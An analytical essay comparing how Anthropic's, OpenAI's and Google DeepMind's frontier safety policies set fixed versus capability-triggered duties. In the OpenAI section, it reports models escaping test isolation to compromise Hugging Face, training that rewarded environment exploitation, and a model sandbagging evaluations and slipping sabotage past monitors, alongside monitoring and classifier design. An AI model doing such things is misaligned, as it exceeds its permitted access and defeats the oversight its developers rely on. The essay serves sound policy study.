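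That reasoning holds for a thief who keeps the weights private. It is weaker for one who posts them online, because anyone could then remove the model's refusal training. The amendment was not quite what rights law calls a retrogressive measure, because Anthropic lowered the ASL-3 standard before it was in force, when the public had only a promise of protection.

Later that month, Anthropic applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The protections included classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers as it writes them. Anthropic's October 2024 plans had also described slower monitoring of past conversations, rapid repairs after a jailbreak, and exemptions for vetted users such as safety testers. Anthropic planned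 to protect the model's weights by requiring more than one person to approve access and by planting fake copies that would expose an intruder.

Here the scaling duty worked largely as intended. When Anthropic developed a more capable model, it added protections that its earlier models had not needed. Because the safeguards were ready in time, the episode did not test whether the company would have stopped without them.

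### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended the general duty to stop. Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones might set the pace. The policy still required the company to delay in a few situations that depend on its competitors, such as when it has a clear lead, but otherwise made pausing optional. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in version 3.4 it wrote that it "would strongly consider" doing so.

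The rewritten policy also no longer lists the controls that future safety levels would require. Anthropic still uses the term ASL-3 for protections it already has, but there is no ASL-4 list for more capable models. Instead, the policy describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make, for instance that people who use or steal a model will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument.

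Version 3.4 contains provisions of five kinds, and they differ in how firmly they bind the company.

| Kind of provision | Examples | What the duty depends on | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed procedures | A Risk Report every three to six months; channels for staff to report violations; a yearly outside review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures | Nothing; they apply whatever the models can do | Firm |
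| Protections that Anthropic will not go below | The ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons | Nothing, now that they are in force | Firm on overall strength, though details may change |
| Duties that model capability triggers | Protections for more kinds of use if a model could help invent new weapons; outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports once AI dramatically speeds up AI research | What the models can do, as Anthropic judges it | Mixed, because some restate public goals |
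| Public goals | Dated targets in the Frontier Safety Roadmap for security, alignment, safeguards and policy | Anthropic's own plans | "not hard commitments" |
| Recommendations for the whole industry | Security against well-funded attackers; controls that restrain even a company's chief executive | Partly on what other developers do | Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |

### Reports and protections

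The fixed procedures resemble the Covenant's duties to monitor and report. They cost little compared with training a model, and Anthropic must follow them however capable its models are. A Risk Report must cover every model the company has released, as well as internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those already reported. In each report, Anthropic must present the evidence on what the models can do, describe its protections, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it.

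Anthropic publishes risk reports on a fixed schedule, but the work involved grows as its models become more capable. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has more than sixty pages on the risk that a misaligned model might cause harm in a high-stakes setting, such as by sabotaging the company's research. The report includes Claude's review of the argument, although Claude is the model family under assessment. Between reports, Anthropic must provide a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has analyzed publicly.

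Anthropic may redact the public version of the report. As one safeguard against abuse, some employees see the full report and can object if the public version leaves out something important. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to show the full report to all staff with regular clearance, but now it must show it to at least 200 people. The company attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some information. The new minimum is easy to verify, but it doesn't rise as the workforce grows, so the share of employees who can compare the two versions may well shrink.

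Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and the board receives a summary every quarter. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. The yearly outside review assesses only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether the outcome was safe. Audrey Chapman prefers duties of conduct like this because data is missing, but that is a weaker excuse for Anthropic, which knows a great deal about its own models.

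The ASL-3 protections began as a scaling duty and have become a fixed minimum. Anthropic added them when its models grew more capable, and now promises to "maintain or improve" them. It may replace particular controls if the new ones are at least as robust. The classifiers must be at least as robust as the first set Anthropic deployed, and an outside tester could in principle compare them by running the same attacks against both. For security, the policy mentions only "a number of noteworthy security controls", which would be hard to measure.

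A weaker rule against backsliding applies to other protections. Once Anthropic has described a protection in a Risk Report, it must keep to the description or report noteworthy changes, and it should make "a strong attempt" to prevent lasting changes from significantly raising the risk. Anthropic therefore mostly has to disclose a step backward, whereas the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights expects a state to justify one.

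### Where the duties stop growing

Anthropic's safeguards grow less with model capability than the old levels implied. One example is the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which the company revised in May 2026. A model crosses it if it can replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world whose skills now limit the development of such weapons. With the model's help, a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could create and release a weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse.

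At that point, Anthropic will extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. It will also identify the most worrying routes to an attack and give policymakers recommendations for detecting them early. It recommends that the industry adopt stronger security, roughly at the fourth of RAND's five levels, so that even a well-staffed attacker would be unlikely to steal the weights, but it does not commit to this itself.

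Much of the remaining growth depends on the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic can miss a Roadmap goal without breaching its policy, but it must publish the result, and it promises to "strive to avoid" weakening goals just because it cannot reach them. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was to find jailbreaks for the chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program, which pays people who find them. The company had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by 1 January 2027. It built an automated system, compared it with its bounties from April to September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026.

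A promise with a date and a comparison group is much easier to grade than a promise of adequate safeguards. Anthropic archived the goal after completing it and did not make it a new minimum, so any lasting protection comes from the softer rule about describing and reporting changes. The company can also add goals that no threshold requires. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes an October goal for a policy framework on how fast AI research should go.

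None of these provisions depends on the developer's capacity. The policy gives a senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources", but does not specify a share of revenue, staff or computing power. If Anthropic's income doubled while its models stayed the same, its duties under the policy would not change.

### How fast is twice as fast?

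Anthropic's most demanding threshold concerns AI that automates research, particularly research on AI itself. Anthropic fears that AI systems could build better successors so quickly that other dangers would arrive before anyone had prepared for them. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress has dramatically accelerated, probably because of automated research.

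Acceleration counts as dramatic if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in AI capabilities that is twice as fast as each of two baselines. The first is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The second is the fastest rate it has seen without such help, sustained over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

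Because progress compounds, doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which multiplies effective compute by 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. A company progressing at double the rate would therefore make an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold gain.

In this example, if computing power still grew only 3 times that year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, since 3 × 27 = 81. At the normal rate of 3 times a year, that gain takes three years, so AI would have to triple the speed of algorithmic progress to double the speed of progress overall. If the company also bought enough chips for computing power to grow 9 times, a 9-fold improvement in algorithms would be enough, but half of the acceleration would then come from the chips. Anthropic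 also warns against equating its threshold with researchers getting twice as much done, because doubling the work put into research does not necessarily double the progress.

The company has found this threshold hard to define. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 ruled out that reading. In July 2026, version 3.4 settled another case, in which AI tools speed up research while something else slows it down.

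Suppose good ideas were becoming scarce, so that effective compute would grow only 3 times a year without AI tools but continues to grow 9 times with them. AI would have doubled the rate of progress, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold met because progress is no faster than in the best earlier period. It argues that such a trend might just continue, while the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement. That is a reasonable definition of a runaway process, but it means that a company could rely on AI for half its progress without reaching the threshold.

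Anthropic used to have an earlier trigger. From March 2025, it had to write a detailed case about the risks of misaligned models once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the one containing this trigger. Anthropic now has to discuss misalignment in every Risk Report, so this part of the old scaling duty has become a fixed one. The company concedes that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

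### What becomes due

Once AI research has sped up enough, Anthropic plans to complete "moonshot" projects to protect its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers. It will keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behavior by employees or models, and training that departs from the published principles for its models. It will systematically assess how Claude tends to behave, partly by studying the model's inner workings, and will test its own auditing methods by trying to fool them. Its internal teams should be better at finding jailbreaks than its bug bounty participants are. Risk Reports must describe progress on all of these commitments, and at least one outside expert must review the reports.

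Each item begins with "we will", but a footnote explains that this part of the policy summarizes commitments from elsewhere and adds no new ones. The moonshot projects and the jailbreak work also appear in the Roadmap, whose goals are not hard commitments, so the list is not a set of conditions for continuing to develop AI. Anthropic may still do this work, and it had finished the jailbreak goal before it announced that it had reached the threshold.

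Outside review has a firmer basis, because a separate section requires it when a report covers a model over the threshold and is too redacted for readers to judge the company's conclusions. Anthropic must give reviewers an almost unredacted report and ask for public comments within 30 days. Neither the reviewing organization nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic. They must keep confidential details secret but are otherwise free to criticize the report and the company's conduct. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company went beyond this requirement in October 2026, when it began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's.

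Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry who reach this threshold show that their models would not make even attackers backed by a leading state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. They should show the same for malicious employees, which could mean restricting what the chief executive can do. In version 2.2, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 standard because it judged that they mattered little to the risks of the time. The recommendation for this higher threshold covers them, but Anthropic does not promise to follow it unilaterally.

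### Who decides

Anthropic decides whether it has reached the threshold. The policy's wording is "if we determine", and no outside body has to agree. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, including its judgments about thresholds, and make the final decision on whether the company goes ahead with development or release. The Responsible Scaling Officer also decides how to interpret the policy when questions arise.

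The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of these decisions afterward. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Trust as a body of financially disinterested trustees who can elect a majority of the board. The board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report in advance if Anthropic's case for proceeding depends heavily on marginal risk, the risk that its models add to what other developers' models already pose. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review. These powers check the chief executive, but they operate inside the company and do not let the Trust make the decision about the threshold.

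Anthropic made that decision in November 2026. On the 9th, it released a safety report on its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 and stated, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. The next day, it told prospective investors in the amended registration statement that the company had met the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the decision depended on what Anthropic expected from future models and from its overall rate of progress. METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold in July.

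It makes sense to count expectations because a faster trend shows up in test scores only after the research behind it is over, so safeguards triggered by the scores will be late. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than results. Zinner notes that the filing did not identify the future models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expected and when, and he found no separate announcement of the decision. Anthropic was also still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, which is odd under an if-then rule, since the purpose of such a rule is to settle the implications beforehand.

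Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported for CNN that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security could keep up. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reported a delay in training. The list of duties for the automated-research threshold includes neither step. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented the company's recent actions as voluntary first steps toward rules he wants in law. He continued to reject a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, whereas the policy's old clause required a model without adequate safeguards to wait until they were ready.

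## What is fixed and what grows in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework?

When a model reaches the most dangerous capability level in OpenAI's policy, the company must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards that level requires. Anthropic dropped a duty of this kind in February 2026, but OpenAI still has one. OpenAI had not described the safeguards for that level when it adopted the current version of its policy in April 2025. In August 2026 it had a model, Astra, that seemed to need them.

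### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy that dates from December 2023. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A cyberattack that cost a hospital chain 50 million dollars would be far below that threshold, and OpenAI handles risks of that size through its other rules.

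OpenAI tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An ability qualifies for tracking if it could plausibly lead to severe harm and evaluators can measure it. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI keeps a second list of abilities that it studies but doesn't yet track, including long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction) and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

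Each tracked area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical.

| Area | A model is High if it can | A model is Critical if it can |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
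| AI self-improvement | Help as much as a strong mid-career engineer assigned to every OpenAI researcher in 2024 | Do research at a superhuman level, or produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

The levels differ in when safeguards are required. A High model makes an existing danger considerably worse, so OpenAI must have security controls while building it and adequate safeguards before deploying it. A Critical model creates an unprecedented danger, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Suppose engineers find halfway through training that a model can help a novice make a known pathogen. They may finish training it under good security while they build protections against misuse, but they would have to stop if the model could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous pathogen.

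Most of the framework scales with model capability, and the main fixed duty is to test. Before each release of a frontier model, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the scores with warning levels it chose in advance. It must also test agents that only its own staff use, if they substantially advance what its models can do. It promises to publish results for major releases and to review the framework at least once a year. No duty depends on the company's revenue or headcount. The chief executive or a designee must provide resources "where necessary".

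Version 2 replaced OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model that posed more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI explained that the low and medium levels had played no part in its actual work. It also stopped checking safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, agreed that this method was badly confused, because a model that refuses a plain request may still comply when jailbroken. The critique was more critical of the changes to outside scrutiny. The first version had promised independent audits of the test results, a commitment that the critique says OpenAI ignored, and version 2 calls for outside testing only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it.

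### Advice without a veto

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, oversees the framework. It reads the test results and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold or needs a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. If a model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report that lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the remaining risk. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing it further, or adding protections.

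The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. They also appoint the group's members and chair for one-year terms, and can decide without the group's participation. OpenAI says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse a decision, but only if it chooses to use that power.

The group can therefore record a warning but cannot stop a release. This limit matters most where the written standard is vague, because a chief executive who overrules the group there has not clearly broken any rule.

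### What version 2 left undefined

For High models, OpenAI gave pages of example safeguards: refusal training, user monitoring, access only for vetted users, and a long list of security practices. For Critical models, it gave one instruction, to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework does not include such a standard. OpenAI said it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

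The instruction is unclear in several ways. It is better read as requiring OpenAI to both write the standard and meet it, because the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. Read alone, though, it would let OpenAI resume work as soon as the standard was written. "Further development" could mean all work on the model or only the training that makes it more capable, and it might or might not include the model's successors. The framework also doesn't specify how much risk can remain under "sufficiently minimize". According to the critique, the phrase would fit any level of danger equally well, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

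OpenAI had some justification for leaving the standard for Critical models blank, since nobody had built one in 2025 and a detailed list of protections might have been wrong by the time anyone needed it. But the company would then have to write the standard when it already had a valuable model nearly finished. Anthropic had tried to avoid a similar problem with an early promise to define each level's tests in advance, but it later withdrew that promise.

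Even the rules for the High level were open to dispute. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach High in cybersecurity, and safety experts accused the company of skipping the protections against misalignment that this level requires for large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that these protections were required only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. The framework mentions autonomy where it describes the risk, but not where it lists the required protections. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) recounted the dispute in July, after a far more serious event had revived it.

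### The Hugging Face incident and Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its models with safeguards reduced. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and put its review under the oversight of the board's Safety and Security Committee.

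Several outside experts thought the models had already reached Critical. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that this followed from "a plain reading" of the threshold, but he acknowledged that OpenAI could disagree based on the words "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the rating and continued to treat Sol as High.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and said it would have government agencies and safety organizations test the model.

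Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader slowdown. The company had stopped some reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many smaller jobs that it had not yet moved to more secure systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic saw no need to pause because it believed its guardrails prevented the behavior that might require it.

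OpenAI later explained the two-week pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September. It wrote that it had paused this training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its systems. The longer hold on larger runs gave it time to set higher safety and security standards for training future versions of Astra, while smaller-scale work continued under tighter controls. Fortune set the two-week pause beside the framework's halt clause, but OpenAI's account does not quite support reading the pause as an application of that clause.

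OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release, and on 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. So OpenAI never publicly called Astra Critical while also saying that it lacked adequate safeguards. The company deserves some credit for slowing down before it had proof. Still, nobody has seen what the halt clause requires when OpenAI knows that a model is Critical and doesn't have the safeguards.

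### What the monitoring costs

The new monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. When something looks wrong, they pass the case to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorized access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

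OpenAI estimated that monitoring would take compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it monitors. Inference is running a model to produce output, which happens during reinforcement learning as well as in everyday use. If monitored inference used 40 of every 100 units of the company's computing power, the monitoring would take about 8 more. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described the compute needed for monitoring as "a fifth of the machine", which would be true only if OpenAI monitored everything the machine did. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI would not bill customers for the monitoring.

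This kind of cost grows with use. A small developer would pay a fifth of a small amount, so a duty to monitor is more affordable for everyone than a duty to employ, say, a fixed number of security staff. The developer would still have to build the monitoring system and keep people on call to respond to its alerts, and those costs do not shrink in proportion to use.

### Was the remaining risk small enough?

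The case that Astra was Critical looks strong. It scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did much better than Sol on this test, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led assessments, it also found and exploited new flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system.

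To release such a model, OpenAI had to say what would count as adequate protection. *Path to Astra* requires safeguards that prevent malicious people from using Astra to attack well-defended systems, and that quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. This comes closest to the standard missing from version 2, although it covers only cybersecurity and sets no numerical limit.

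Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI relies on other safeguards to deal with the requests Astra doesn't refuse, including separate classifiers and stricter treatment of accounts it considers risky. It also planned to limit access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, starting with a small group of testers.

OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident and added honeypots, which are tempting targets that a well-behaved model should leave alone. Without its production safeguards, Sol went after them in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra also never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had blocked one of its actions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior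 as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

Most of these figures show a large improvement over Sol, one of the models that had broken into another company's systems two months earlier. But Astra is better at hacking than Sol, so behaving twice as well is not obviously good enough. The honeypot result is better evidence because zero is low regardless of how Sol did. Even so, as the critique argued about behavioral tests in general, a model could pass all of these tests if it took harmful actions very rarely, or only when it believed nobody was testing it.

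Another finding in the safety overview made that worry harder to dismiss. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI stressed that these results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it had seen no sign of reasoning hidden in code. But monitoring is one of the layers meant to contain Astra if its training fails. If a model can fail a capability test on purpose without being caught, a low score is a weaker reason to leave off the next set of safeguards.

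OpenAI may well have been right to release the model, given the limits on access and the number of layers. Outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was, because the company did not estimate the remaining risk in either post. It also did not mention the Safety Advisory Group in the safety overview, so that document does not show whether the group recommended the release.

### Would a fixed duty to monitor have helped?

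Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it judged riskiest, mainly frontier models in internal use and frontier reinforcement learning. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Constantin reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

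This is a serious problem for duties that begin at a threshold. The models escaped during a test of their hacking ability, which is meant to find out how dangerous a model is. If monitoring starts only once a developer knows that a model is dangerous, the test used to find that out goes unmonitored. The test is also likely to be risky, since the framework requires testers to use a version of the model that almost never refuses. That is sensible, because refusals would hide what the model can do, but it removes a layer of protection while the developer is looking for the most harmful behavior.

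A fixed duty could require OpenAI to monitor any run in which a model can execute code or use tools, however weak the company believes the model to be. Engineers know before a run starts whether the model has tools, but they have to estimate its hacking ability. Such a rule would have covered the model that escaped. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, which supports the general idea.

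Earlier warnings give reason not to rely on monitoring, though. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that an internal team noticed models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a security tool flagged agents moving through OpenAI's network on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI therefore already had some detection in place, and more alerts would have achieved little if staff had treated them the same way.

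Monitoring also does not address the causes. The isolation had failed, and The Next Web reported that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists monitoring as one part of a four-part plan, with containment, alignment and incident response. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that even this plan is too modest, and that the company is treating a deep problem as a mostly ordinary one. Independent evidence covers only part of what happened. By their own account in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week of 7 to 13 July. The public depends largely on what OpenAI has chosen to report about the warnings in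 May and June.

Someone who prefers thresholds could add that OpenAI set this one in the wrong place. Sol was already High in cybersecurity, and the framework's examples of protection against misalignment at that level include a second AI that supervises an agent's actions. On this view, OpenAI needed to lower the threshold or apply the existing one more faithfully, and a duty to monitor every weak model would mostly produce false alarms.

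That argument is right about very weak models, but it doesn't fully answer Pachocki's point. A lower threshold helps only if the developer places each new model on the correct side of it, and OpenAI had misjudged this one. A fixed duty to monitor models that use tools would have closed the gap in coverage, but it would have had a good chance of preventing the break-in only if combined with a duty to stop when an alert remains unexplained. OpenAI's new procedure contains something close to that second duty. In June, on-call staff could let the evaluation run because they saw no need to stop it, while under the August rule they would have to show that a top-priority alarm was false. This change is probably as important as the extra detectors, and it resembles the rule that a state claiming to lack resources must prove it.

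OpenAI still requires the new monitoring only for models at least as capable as Sol, and only during reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools. It extended the requirement to all inference with tools for Astra alone. If the company mistakenly judged a future model to be weaker than Sol, the same gap could open again.

### The preparedness team

During these events, OpenAI reorganized the people who assess catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Constantin (2026) summarized that report in *OpenAI preparedness team* on 17 August and added OpenAI's denial the next day. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and explained that research leaders for each of the three tracked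 areas report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

Both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular risks. They disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists in any meaningful sense, and outsiders have no good way to settle that. Specialists who work close to the researchers may notice problems sooner, but they could more easily miss dangers that span several subjects, such as a model that hacks its way out of a biology test.

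Nothing in version 2 prevented the change. The document names the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board committee, but it sets no minimum number of safety staff and requires no dedicated team. Either fixed requirement would have given the dispute a factual answer, because anyone with the staff list could have checked whether OpenAI complied.

### The promised rewrite

On 18 August OpenAI also told reporters that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It had expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but it did not, and *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version. In May OpenAI (2026) had called this framework the foundation of its approach when it published a separate document on legal compliance. No third version appears to have come out by early December.

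OpenAI has published parts of what a new version of the Preparedness Framework might contain. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is an organized, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough, and industries such as aviation already use them. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

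The guidelines would change who can stop a training run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes a review in which a colleague who did not help write the argument writes a dissent identifying possible flaws in it, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if a priority alert goes unanswered for too long. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group could only advise, so a veto for the head of safety would be a real increase in power. Everyone with a veto still works for OpenAI, and the company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

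A further OpenAI post on 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, divided the company's safeguards into those for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reported that OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, the company can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

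As reported, these rules come closer to a fixed floor than anything in version 2. They apply during training, before anyone has established what the model can do, and an auditor could time the 35 seconds. However, OpenAI has announced them in posts about its current practice, and the framework's procedure for approving changes doesn't cover rules outside the framework. OpenAI still has not written the Critical standards for biological weapons and for AI self-improvement, and version 2 instructs it to halt until it has.

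## What do Google DeepMind and other developers treat as fixed?

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, requires most safeguards only before a model leaves the company. Its one condition for further training is adequate security for the weights. It has no equivalent of OpenAI's instruction to halt development when a model reaches the most dangerous level. Google DeepMind still listed version 3.1 as the latest at the end of July, and no newer version appears to have come out since. In October, Google used the framework's categories to assess a new model, Gemini 4 Argon.

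### Two levels and an alarm

Google built the framework around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To set one, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so. The framework has one CCL each for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and two for AI research. A model reaches the weapons CCL if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to add to the expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

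The CCLs for AI research resemble Anthropic's threshold but are less exact. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress "substantially" faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. Anthropic needed several revisions to explain what it meant by twice as fast. Google gave no figure, which avoided that difficulty but left outsiders with nothing to measure against.

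Version 3.1 added two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers weapons, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness, a model's ability to evade basic oversight and to discover and use facts about where it is running. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomed these earlier triggers but found both definitions vague. Google doesn't explain how many deaths or how much damage separates "significant" from "severe", so the same weapons test could support either label. A model reaches the stealth level when Google "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control. That wording is hard to test, but it is cautious because uncertainty is enough to trigger the extra work.

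Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below its CCLs, in case a model crosses a CCL before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google studies how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan, which usually involves applying safeguards. But if the model is far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may simply be to move the alert threshold.

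Suppose the alert is set at a score of 70 on a virology test, a new model scores 75, and experts conclude that the questions were easier than they had thought. Raising the alert to 85 would then be sensible. But a company in a hurry could reach the same conclusion every time a model passed the alert, and the framework does not require Google to publish the old and new values.

### What Google requires at each stage

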